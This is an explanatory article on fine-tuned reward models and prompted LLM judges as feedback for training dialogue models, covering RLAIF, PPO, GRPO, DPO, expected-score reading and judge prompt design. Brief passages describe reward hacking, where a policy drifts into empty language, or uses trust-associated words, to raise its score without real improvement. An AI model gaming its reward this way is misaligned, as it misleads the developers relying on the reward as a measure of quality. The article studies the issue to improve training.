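# Fine-tuned reward models and prompted judges as feedback for training dialogue models

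## What is AI feedback, and whose judgement does it carry?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on judgements from another model. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people supply the judgements. Developers turned to RLAIF largely because model judgements cost far less. In a conversational system, the model being trained is the dialogue model, which researchers also call the policy. Each of its replies receives a number called the reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

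Developers can get a language model to rate dialogue in two ways. They can describe in a prompt what a good reply looks like and use a general model as a prompted judge. Or they can train a model further on already rated dialogues until it outputs ratings itself, which makes it a fine-tuned reward model. In *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025) chose fine-tuning to score twelve impressions that a whole conversation leaves, including trust and empathy, because they thought prompting handled this task badly. They call their method RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), although people provided the ratings used to train the reward model.

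### One reply through the loop

Suppose a user writes that she failed her driving test. Her message and whatever came before it are the context. The dialogue model replies with a line of sympathy and a question about what went wrong. It generates this reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The scorer takes the context and the reply and returns a number, perhaps 6.1 out of 10 for empathy. A training algorithm then adjusts the dialogue model's weights, the parameters that determine its token probabilities, to make the reply slightly more or less likely in that context. The process repeats with another context.

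Yoshida and colleagues used one impression as the reward in each run of this loop, so training for trust and training for empathy produced separate models. The scorer never supplies a better reply, which is the main difference from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to reproduce a finished answer.

RLHF is the best-known version of the loop. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. Developers first use SFT to turn a raw text-completing model into one that answers questions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. Under the usual training rule, the gap between two answers' scores gives the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one point means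 about a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices. The reward model then scores new answers in place of people while reinforcement learning adjusts the policy.

### From a score to an update

A reward of 6.1 means little on its own, since almost any reply might get a 7 in an easy context. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) therefore keeps an extra copy of the model, the value function, which predicts the reward to expect from each point in the reply. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how far a batch of replies can move the model. Lambert explains that it compares a token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the version that wrote the reply. Once that ratio has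 moved past a set margin in the intended direction, the token has no further effect on the update. With a margin of 0.2, PPO stops raising the probability of a token from a good reply once it is 1.2 times as likely as before.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the value function and so saves the memory that the extra copy takes up. The dialogue model writes several replies to the same context, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four replies score 4, 5, 5 and 6, their advantages are about -1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 give the same advantages. A scorer's trivial distinctions can therefore affect the dialogue model's training as much as its large ones, and Lambert notes a proposal to remove the division for a related reason.

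Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no scoring during training at all. It learns from a fixed set of pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected reply. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, write the quantity that it minimises, for one pair, as

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

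Here *x* is the context, *y_w* the accepted reply and *y_l* the rejected one. The model under training is π_θ, the starting model is π_SFT, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the ratio of the accepted reply's probability to the rejected reply's rises relative to the same ratio under the starting model.

DPO normally needs no separate reward model, because human choices can go directly into its formula. Yoshida and colleagues still used one to label the pairs. The dialogue model wrote two replies to each context, and the reply that the reward model scored higher became the accepted one. The size of the gap makes no difference, so a pair scored 6.1 and 6.0 counts as much as a pair scored 9 and 2.

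Training on a reward usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, give the objective as

$$(1-\beta)\, r(y \mid x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

where *r* is the reward and the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.05. The penalty exists because a reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. Left free to move, a policy can wander into strange or empty language that happens to score well, which is reward hacking: the reward goes up and the quality it stands for does not. GRPO normally puts the same penalty into its loss, and in DPO the two ratios to the starting model do a similar job.

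### Who judged, and how the scorer came about

None of these algorithms depends on where the scores came from. Sharma and colleagues use the same equations for RLHF and RLAIF, which differ only in whether a person or a language model picks the better reply.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). They set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, generated pairs of replies to provocative prompts, and gave each pair to a language model as a multiple-choice question with one principle drawn at random. The probabilities the model gave to options A and B became the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons. The team then trained a single reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so over 40 per cent of the comparisons came from people.

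Lee and colleagues separated the two sources the following year. In their main method, Google's PaLM 2 compared pairs of replies, and a smaller reward model learned from those comparisons alone. Human evaluators rated the results about as highly as those of RLHF. Lee and colleagues also tried direct-RLAIF, which skips the reward model and instead has a prompted judge score each new reply from 1 to 10 during training.

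That judge worked zero-shot, meaning its prompt contained instructions but no scored examples. A few-shot prompt adds examples, which can give a model a particular person's judgement without changing its weights. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested this in games and negotiations. In one of the games, the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. The prompt listed ten proposals, the response to each, and whether the user found that response desirable. GPT-3 then judged new cases, and its answers were converted into rewards of 1 or 0. For most of the experiments, the researchers wrote the users' preferences themselves (for example, reject anything under 30 per cent), so the human judgement was partly simulated.

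Two questions place all of these methods: who made the judgements, and whether the scorer came from prompting or from training.

| Source of the judgements | Scorer made by prompting | Scorer made by training |
|---|---|---|
| People | Kwon and colleagues: a user's examples in the prompt | Yoshida and colleagues: human ratings of whole dialogues; also ordinary RLHF |
| A language model | Lee and colleagues, direct-RLAIF: scores from 1 to 10 during training | Lee and colleagues, main method: reward model trained on PaLM 2's choices |
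| Both | | Bai and colleagues: machine labels for harm, human labels for helpfulness |

Yoshida and colleagues' method belongs in the same category as InstructGPT because its reward model learned from human ratings. Human annotators rated 1,600 Japanese conversations between people and an earlier dialogue system, scoring each from 0 to 10 on each of the twelve impressions. No prompted judge labelled any of the data. The method counts as RLAIF only because they define the term by the source of the reward, which is a model based on a language model. That definition would also cover nearly all of RLHF. Bai and colleagues made much the same point in 2022 when they observed that the reward in RLHF already comes from a model and not from direct human oversight.

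It seems more useful to define AI feedback by whose judgement it carries. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one reply to another with an AI proxy for that probability. It then examines how well the proxy matches people and how its bias affects the model trained on it. On this definition, the reward model of Yoshida and colleagues belongs to human feedback because it imitates a group of annotators, though it uses their ratings instead of the usual comparisons.

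The source of feedback affects the kind of error to expect. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Disagreement between raters tends to average out as ratings accumulate, but a prompted judge with a fixed bias repeats it in every label, so collecting more labels does not help. The rule is rough, and Lambert also lists biases that human raters pass on, such as a preference for long answers and flattery. A reward model trained on ratings is also limited by the particular raters and conversations behind them. A prompted judge reflects human judgement too, because people wrote its instructions and, in many cases, helped to train the underlying model.

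### Measuring agreement with people

Yoshida and colleagues compare scorers by Spearman correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how far two sets of scores put the same items in the same order. Take five invented conversations, with trust ratings from people and from two scorers, and each item's rank in brackets:

| Conversation | People | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (1) | 6.2 (2) | 7 (2) |
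| B | 7 (2) | 6.4 (1) | 5 (4) |
| C | 6 (3) | 5.9 (3) | 8 (1) |
| D | 4 (4) | 5.1 (4) | 3 (5) |
| E | 2 (5) | 5.0 (5) | 6 (3) |

When there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. Scorer X swaps A and B and gets everything else in order, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 - 12/120, or 0.9. For Scorer Y they add up to 14, and ρ is 1 - 84/120, or 0.3.

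Scorer X gets a correlation of 0.9 even though it rates conversation E three points too high and squeezes all its scores into a narrow band. The correlation doesn't reflect such errors, but they are mostly harmless for DPO and GRPO, because DPO uses only the order of two replies and GRPO removes the group's average and spread. A more serious limitation is that this correlation compares different conversations, whereas training compares replies to the same context. The correlation is also undefined for a scorer that gives every conversation the same score, since that produces no ranking.

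### The price of the labels

Human ratings are the expensive part of a scorer like the one Yoshida and colleagues built. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single piece of human preference data costs about one dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a frontier model costs less than one cent. Those figures are for comparing answers. Rating a 32-turn conversation on twelve questions probably takes longer, and 1,600 such conversations require at least 19,200 ratings.

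Yoshida and colleagues give encouraging first evidence that a trained scorer is worth the cost of its labels. Their larger reward model reached correlations of around 0.8, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for a prompted GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and Lambert observes that leading language models now get extensive training for judging. Lambert concludes that developers generally do not need to train their own judge unless the task involves substantial private information that is not on the public internet. It is not obvious whether people's impressions of a long conversation count as that sort of information.

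The number of labels also matters. In the Ultimatum Game, Kwon and colleagues also trained a small supervised scorer on the same examples they gave GPT-3. With ten examples, the two did about equally well. With one example, the supervised scorer's accuracy dropped, while GPT-3 stayed accurate as long as the prompt included a short explanation. This suggests that training a scorer helps little when there are very few labels, although a game with a simple accept-or-reject rule is very different from open conversation.

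AI labels are useful only if they improve the dialogue model by some measure other than the reward itself, so closer agreement with people would not be enough to show that they work. Even when the model does improve, the scorer may not be the cause. Sharma and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from RLAIF in popular open models arose because GPT-3.5 had written the answers for the SFT stage, while the stronger GPT-4 had supplied the feedback. When they used GPT-4 to write the answers, plain SFT matched or beat the full RLAIF procedure. They caution against applying this result to human feedback, since people find it easier to compare answers than to write them.

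## How does a prompted language model produce a reward?

A prompted judge generates text token by token, like the dialogue model. To use it as a scorer, developers write a prompt whose natural next token is a number, then convert the model's output into a reward. Small choices in either step affect how much the dialogue model can learn.

### Writing the prompt

The prompt that Lee and colleagues used for direct-RLAIF on helpful dialogue begins by telling the model it is an expert rater of helpful and honest replies and should give a score from 1 to 10. It then defines 1 as a useless and dishonest reply and 10 as a perfectly helpful and honest one. The conversation so far comes next, followed by the reply to be scored. Their version for summaries ends with "SCORE:", which makes a number the most likely continuation.

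To reward empathy, a developer would replace the definition, perhaps asking how well the system shows that it understands the user's feelings. Any few-shot examples go between the instructions and the new case, each with a conversation and the score it should get. The developer can also ask for an explanation before the score, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. When Lee and colleagues had a model compare pairs of replies, they first had it write an explanation, then added that explanation to the prompt and asked for the verdict.

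The choice of scale matters partly because a score is easiest to read when it is a single token. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of a target score of 3.8, which a model writes as a 3, a point and an 8. The probability of the 3 is then a poor guide to the score, because it depends partly on what the model might write next. Using whole numbers avoids this problem but means rounding 3.8 to 4, and such rounding matters most when the score will be used for training. *REAL* (2026), which trains a judge instead of just prompting one, rescales wider ranges to the digits 0 to 9 and converts the predictions back afterwards.

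### Most likely score or expected score

The obvious way to get the score is to let the model write it. If the software always picks the likeliest token, the reward is the most likely score. Lee and colleagues used the expected score instead. They took the probability of each number from 1 to 10, rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, and computed

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

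where *P(i | y, x)* is the probability of score *i* for reply *y* in context *x*. A final step mapped the result onto the range from -1 to 1.

Suppose a judge scores two replies to the user who failed her driving test:

| | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Reply B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.3 |

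The expected score of reply A is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8, or 7.1, and the same sum for reply B gives 7.3. Both replies have 7 as their most likely score, so using only that score produces a tie. The judge's slight preference for B shows only in the probabilities. *TrustJudge* (2025) states as a theorem that two different distributions can share a most likely score but have different expected scores. Expected scores can also coincide (a certain 7 and an even split between 6 and 8 both average 7), but this should happen much less often.

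Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether such slight leanings are useful by having four judges assess pairs of replies with a known better one. On a scale from 1 to 9, and without written reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 per cent of the pairs in the RewardBench test set, and those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35 per cent. On these tied pairs, the expected score picked the better reply 72 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 69 per cent for Llama, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the remaining pairs, the most likely score and the expected score were about equally accurate, so ties explain most of the difference between them. Across all judges, prompts and test sets, the expected score did better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

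Using a finer scale did not eliminate ties. When Wang and colleagues widened the scoring range to 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, at 20 per cent, while Llama's tied less often but still at 24 per cent.

Later results mostly agree. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared the two readings with a large Qwen3 model as the judge. Using the expected score raised the result on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, from 0.698 to 0.744, and agreement with human choices on another test from 60.4 to 62.7 per cent. On that second test, though, the Spearman correlation with human judgements was slightly lower, at 0.67 rather than 0.70. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that scores based on the whole distribution usually beat a single written score. The best range of scores varied between judges and datasets, so there is probably no single scale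 to recommend.

Developers can compute an expected score only if they have the judge's token probabilities, which they may not have for a commercial model. They could instead estimate it by averaging repeated samples, but this is slow. Reply A's sampled score has a standard deviation of 0.7, so an average of ten samples would typically be off by about 0.22, which is more than the gap between the two replies.

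### What ties do to training

If every reply in a GRPO group gets a 7, every advantage is zero and the dialogue model learns nothing from the group's rewards. When a scorer labels pairs for DPO, a tie means that neither reply can be labelled as preferred. With expected scores, replies A and B form a usable DPO pair, and they get advantages of -1 and 1 as a GRPO group of two.

Ties can be very common. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), one judge gave 274 descriptions from a reinforcement learning task a score of 0 and 731 a score of 9, so half of the pairs compared were ties. When the same judge ranked the descriptions against each other, only 2.7 per cent tied. Combining tied scores with another reward doesn't solve the problem. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies a quality score by a measure of whether a plan succeeds, and proves that if the judge gives every reply in a GRPO group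 the same score, that score doesn't change their ranking.

But breaking a tie helps only if the difference is real, because GRPO can give a trivial gap as much weight as a large one. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes what it treats as a worst case, from recommender systems, where the reward was the share of people who had named an item. A single vote out of 40 could produce the same advantage as all 40. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, while another that also controlled output length trained normally.

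Random error in the judge's scores makes small gaps even less reliable. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus noise and derives how often the noise flips the sign of an advantage, so that training discourages a reply it should encourage. If replies A and B have true scores of 7.1 and 7.3, and the judge makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each, it would rank them in the wrong order about 24 per cent of the time.

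### A test of judge formats in training

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested how these choices affect the models that developers train. Their tasks were medical and scientific questions, not chat. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total positive weight. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last, its reward is 0.7.

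In Zhang and colleagues' standard set-up, the judge considered one criterion per call, wrote a critique and then gave a verdict of true or false. They changed one element at a time, by replacing the verdict with a rating from 0 to 10, moving the critique after the verdict, removing the critique, or putting all the criteria into one call. They trained two policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with eight answers per question. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on two medical and two scientific test sets. The two policies, two judges and four test sets give 16 comparisons for each change.

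The team measured the share of pairs of answers within a group that had identical rewards, and the share of groups in which all eight rewards were the same. If six of the eight answers in a group get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, or 53.6 per cent.

| Change from the standard set-up | Better test score | Fewer tied pairs | Accuracy of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
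| Rating from 0 to 10 | 10 of 16 comparisons | 8 of 8 settings | Higher in 3 of 4 settings with the small judge, lower in 4 of 4 with the stronger one |
| Verdict before critique | 12 of 16, with 2 equal | 2 of 8 | Best of the three critique formats in 5 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | 1 of 8 | Lower in 7 of 8 |

Ratings helped mainly with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. They did better in seven of the eight comparisons with that judge, but in only three of eight with Qwen2.5-3B. Most gains were small. The largest with GPT-OSS-20B raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 0.557 to 0.589 on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions. The same policy's score rose from 0.261 to 0.269 on the medical test HealthBench. Several other differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. In a smaller check with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge, ratings did better on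 three of four tests.

Zhang and colleagues' main finding was that more accurate judgements did not always train better models. They measured accuracy by comparing the judgements with reference labels from three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet they usually trained better policies. With the small judge, ratings were more accurate in three of the four settings but usually trained worse policies.

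The finding calls for some caution, partly because the two accuracy figures are not quite comparable. A rating that is one point off still gets 0.9 for accuracy, while a wrong true-or-false verdict gets 0. Language models also produced the reference labels and the final grades, and GPT-OSS-120B was involved in both.

The order of verdict and critique mattered most with the small judge. Giving the verdict first beat the standard order in all eight comparisons, and raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's ResearchQA score from 0.371 to 0.414. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then base its verdict on it, which can't happen if the verdict comes first. But by that reasoning, a verdict with no critique should work just as well, and it did worse in seven of the eight comparisons. Perhaps asking the judge to justify its verdict changes the verdict, even when the justification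 comes afterwards.

These experiments also suggest that fewer ties don't always mean better training. With the small judge, giving the verdict first produced more tied pairs in all four settings and still trained better policies. The clearest case was Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions with GPT-OSS-20B as judge. Removing the critique raised the share of tied pairs from 34.8 to 69.4 per cent, and 38.8 per cent of groups had no differences at all. Yet the policy scored 0.262 on HealthBench, compared with 0.261 in the standard set-up, and 0.323 compared with 0.321 on the other medical test. The tie figures cover only the first 80 steps of one run, but it seems that GRPO can lose many groups without much harm if the remaining ones are informative.

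Putting all the criteria in one call saves money but generally gave worse results. With the small judge and Qwen3-1.7B, the share of tied pairs on scientific questions rose from 26.3 to 63.6 per cent, and the score on the held-out questions fell from 0.516 to 0.494. The small judge also answered "true" more often, especially for criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. A developer who asks for twelve impressions of a conversation in one call might have the same problems.

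The judge in this study wrote out its ratings and verdicts, so neither were expected scores. The probability it gave to "true" could have served as a finer reward on the same scale. Several of the same researchers had tried another way of getting more information from a verdict. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each token of an answer contributed to the judge's decision and divided the reward among the tokens accordingly. On ResearchQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9 with this method and 65.9 with ordinary GRPO.

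### Examples and reasoning in the prompt

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments on prompt design. They asked PaLM 2 Large to choose between two replies and counted how often it agreed with people. These were comparisons, not scores from 1 to 10, and the figures are percentages:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
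| Basic, with two examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Basic, with reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

Examples helped only with harmlessness. For summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed instructions cut agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 per cent. To check whether they had chosen poor examples, Lee and colleagues tried ten different single examples with the basic prompt, and none beat having no example. They suggest that the model had already learned what makes a good summary. That would fit with Kwon and colleagues' negotiation games, where examples helped because they conveyed one user's preferences, which the model had no other source for.

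Reasoning raised agreement by a point or two at most. The size of the judge had a larger effect. On summaries, agreement dropped from 78.0 per cent with the largest PaLM 2 to 62.7 per cent with the smallest. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the smallest model also picked the same position 56 per cent of the time. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

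Lee and colleagues also trained two summarisation policies with labels from different prompts. Labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning matched people's judgements better than those from the basic prompt, and the resulting policy won more often in human evaluation. But the reward model trained on those labels was less accurate, at 74.2 per cent against 77.9. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect its usefulness in training. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion three years later.

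More recent work gives developers who want an expected score a reason to be wary of reasoning. After writing an explanation, the judge puts nearly all the probability on one number. Wang and colleagues found that, with the scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single replies was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. If a judge put 98 per cent of its probability on 7 for both replies A and B, their expected scores would barely differ.

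When Wang and colleagues used expected scores, the judges were also more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. When the judges scored single replies from RewardBench, leaving out reasoning most helped Prometheus-2-7B, a small model specialised in judging. Its accuracy rose from 64.6 to 75.2 per cent, while GPT-4o's rose only from 87.4 to 88.0. Reasoning did help the smaller models when they had to pick the better of two replies without scoring them. The study used one reasoning prompt per format and did not test the judges in reinforcement learning, so it does not show that reasoning makes judges worse in general.

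Together with the 2026 results on critiques, this makes a fixed rule about reasoning hard to defend. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by varying the judge and the prompting strategy together. It also cites a test of five judges across 25 languages in which agreement averaged only about 0.3, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A prompt that works in English might therefore need to be tested again for Japanese dialogue.

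### Why whole conversations are harder

The prompts above mostly concern a single reply or summary. Yoshida and colleagues wanted scores for qualities such as consistency, personality and empathy throughout a dialogue, but prompted GPT-3.5 agreed only weakly with people on this task. Length is part of the difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) notes that language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text, which makes their evaluations less reliable. *RankJudge* (2026) notes that early tests of judges covered only single exchanges, so a good result on those tests is weak evidence of how well a judge scores long conversations.

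Length alone probably isn't the main obstacle to judging long dialogues. A conversation of 32 turns fits easily into a current model's context. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) found that the effect of conversation length on the truth of answers differed between three models, although it tested models as speakers, not as judges. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn dialogue, three judges gave the same verdict in 94.1 per cent of pairwise comparisons, over 77,481 decisions about individual items. This doesn't prove that the judges agree with people, but it shows that prompted models can judge long dialogues consistently when the questions are specific enough.

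Assessing an impression such as trust is harder for a judge than checking whether an answer mentions a side effect, which only requires finding the sentence. Trust may build up over many turns and vanish after one careless remark, and two people can reasonably weigh that remark differently. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) lists self-coherence and emotional alignment among the qualities that are particularly hard to assess across turns. The paper trains one smaller evaluator on judgments collected from several judges, because calling all the judges every time takes a lot of computation.

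A prompted judge may also use the scale differently from the people who rated the dialogues. A prompt can define 0 and 10 for trust, but the raters also had unwritten habits, such as keeping 9 for exceptional conversations or treating 5 as a mild criticism. Some mismatches are harmless. One of the three *Hy-MultiTurn* judges was 3 to 4 percentage points more lenient than the others, yet all three ranked the tested models almost identically. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that a constant bonus for every reply would not affect GRPO either.

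Uneven use of the scale damages the reward. If a judge gives an 8 to every polite conversation, it erases the differences that people express with 6, 7 and 8, and correcting the average can't restore them. Developers can describe more points on the scale or show the judge examples of rated conversations, but whole conversations are long. Ten examples of 32 turns each would add 320 turns to every call and still not cover all eleven points of a scale from 0 to 10 for even one impression.

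## How is a reward model fine-tuned on rated dialogues?

Ten rated conversations can fill a judge's prompt, but a reward model can be fine-tuned on more than a thousand, because the ratings change its weights and don't have to fit in a prompt. Yoshida and colleagues split their 1,600 rated conversations into 1,280 for training, 160 for validation and 160 for the final test.

### From a conversation to a number

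Each training example contains a dialogue context, a reply, a metric such as trust, and the rating a person gave on that metric. The model reads the context, reply and metric and has to predict the rating, as 吉田, 水上 and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMを用いた対話印象評価による対話システム学習とその分析*, the Japanese version of the paper. The English version lists the rating among the model's inputs, which would give the model the answer.

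After reading the input, a language model holds a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, *h*, that sums up what it has read. Normally its last layer turns *h* into a probability for every possible next token. Yoshida and colleagues added a linear layer, which turns it into one score:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here *w* is a list of learned weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a learned constant. The model writes no text. Its score can be fractional, such as 6.13 or 6.14, so ties should be rare. The formula also allows scores slightly below 0 or above 10.

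The same model handles all twelve metrics, as both 2025 papers state. Replacing trust with empathy in the input changes *h*, and so changes the score. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, Yoshida, Mizukami and Kawano mention multiple reward models, but they are probably counting the prompted and fine-tuned versions they compared.

Training minimises the mean squared error between predicted scores *s* and human ratings *y*:

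$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

Take three invented examples from two conversations:

| Example | Human rating | Predicted score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A, trust | 8 | 6.5 | 2.25 |
| Conversation A, empathy | 6 | 6.2 | 0.04 |
| Conversation B, trust | 3 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

The loss is 3.29 divided by 3, or about 1.10. A model that always predicted the average rating, 5.67, would have a loss of 4.22. Squaring makes large errors count for more, so the next update would mostly raise the trust score for conversation A. The update would change weights throughout the language model as well as in the new layer.

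Squared error also tends to make the model's predictions bunch towards the middle of the scale. If people gave 4 and 8 to two conversations that the model can't tell apart, its best prediction for both is 6. This bunching does little harm if training uses only the order of the scores.

The loss is linked to correlation, which can't directly serve as the error on one example because it describes a whole set of scores. *REAL* proves that the prediction with the lowest expected squared error also gives the highest Pearson correlation, which is like Spearman correlation but uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. The proof doesn't extend to Spearman correlation, which Yoshida and colleagues reported, though the two usually rise together.

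Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-tuned Japanese models, llm-jp-3-1.8b-instruct (1.8 billion parameters) and Swallow-7b-instruct (7 billion). They trained each model for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, using eight processors with 16 examples on each, for 128 examples per update. If each combination of conversation and metric counts as one example, 1,280 conversations give 15,360 examples. The training run was therefore small, with 120 updates per epoch and 1,200 in all.

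Ten passes over so few conversations could lead a model to memorise them. The team therefore chose the final model by validation loss, the error on conversations outside the training set. They used the 7B model to train the dialogue models because it agreed with people much more closely than the 1.8B model did.

A linear layer outputs a score without explaining it, so 吉田 and colleagues estimated how much words that a Japanese emotion dictionary links to trust contributed to the trust scores. They used three methods. Integrated gradients gave these words an average contribution of 1.462, compared with 0.500 for all tokens, and SHAP gave 0.002 and 0.001. Plain gradients reversed the order, at -0.052 and 0.034. The researchers conclude that the model learned to give higher scores for words that convey trust, but the evidence is weak because the three methods disagree. If they are right, a dialogue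 model might earn a higher reward by using such words without becoming more trustworthy.

### Twelve outputs, or the metric as an input

A developer could instead leave the metric out of the input and give the linear layer twelve outputs. For one conversation, the loss would be

$$L = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12}(s_j - y_j)^2$$

where *j* runs over the metrics. The model would then read each conversation once per epoch instead of twelve times, and a single reading would produce all the scores. This design works best when every conversation has all twelve ratings, although training can skip missing ones. Its main drawback is that the list of metrics is fixed. Adding a thirteenth means adding an output and training it on new ratings. The model also has to fit everything relevant to twelve judgements into the same *h*.

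If a reward model takes the metric as an input, a developer can ask it about a new quality, though it may judge that quality poorly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tested a version of this idea on a large scale in *RLBFF*. Their model reads a conversation, a reply and a principle such as "clarity", and predicts whether the reply satisfies the principle. The reward is log P(yes) - log P(no), so probabilities of 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" give a reward of about 1.39, while 0.6 and 0.4 give about 0.41. To make the training data, a language model extracted yes-or-no judgements from human annotators' written comments. After filtering, about 33,000 examples remained, covering 1,414 principles.

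The team compared this model with one trained only on whether replies were helpful. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two tests that mostly concern correctness, the model with many principles scored 83.6 and 76.3, while the helpfulness-only model scored 79.9 and 71.4. When the team gave the model with many principles the same principle for every test item, it scored 81.9 and 70.9. Learning about many qualities therefore doesn't seem to make a model much worse at judging one. But the team didn't test a model with several outputs, so these results don't show which of the two designs suits dialogue impressions better.

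A twelve-output model could be useful in training because it would produce several scores in one pass. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), training on one reward improved the metric it targeted, while training on several together improved both the meaning and the sound of the replies.

### Learning from choices between replies

A pairwise reward model can have the same linear layer with one output, but it learns from people's choices between two replies, as in InstructGPT. The loss is

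$$L = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

where *s_w* is the score of the preferred reply and *s_l* that of the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual rule in RLHF. If the preferred reply scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. Equal scores give 0.69, and if the preferred reply scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so scores of 8 and 7 give the same loss as scores of -13.5 and -14.5. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA point out that such scores can be interpreted only relative to those of other replies to the same prompt. A developer couldn't take a 7 to mean that a reply is fairly trustworthy, or compare it with a 7 in another conversation. This hardly matters for DPO and GRPO, because both compare replies to the same context, and PPO's value function can learn much of the difference between contexts.

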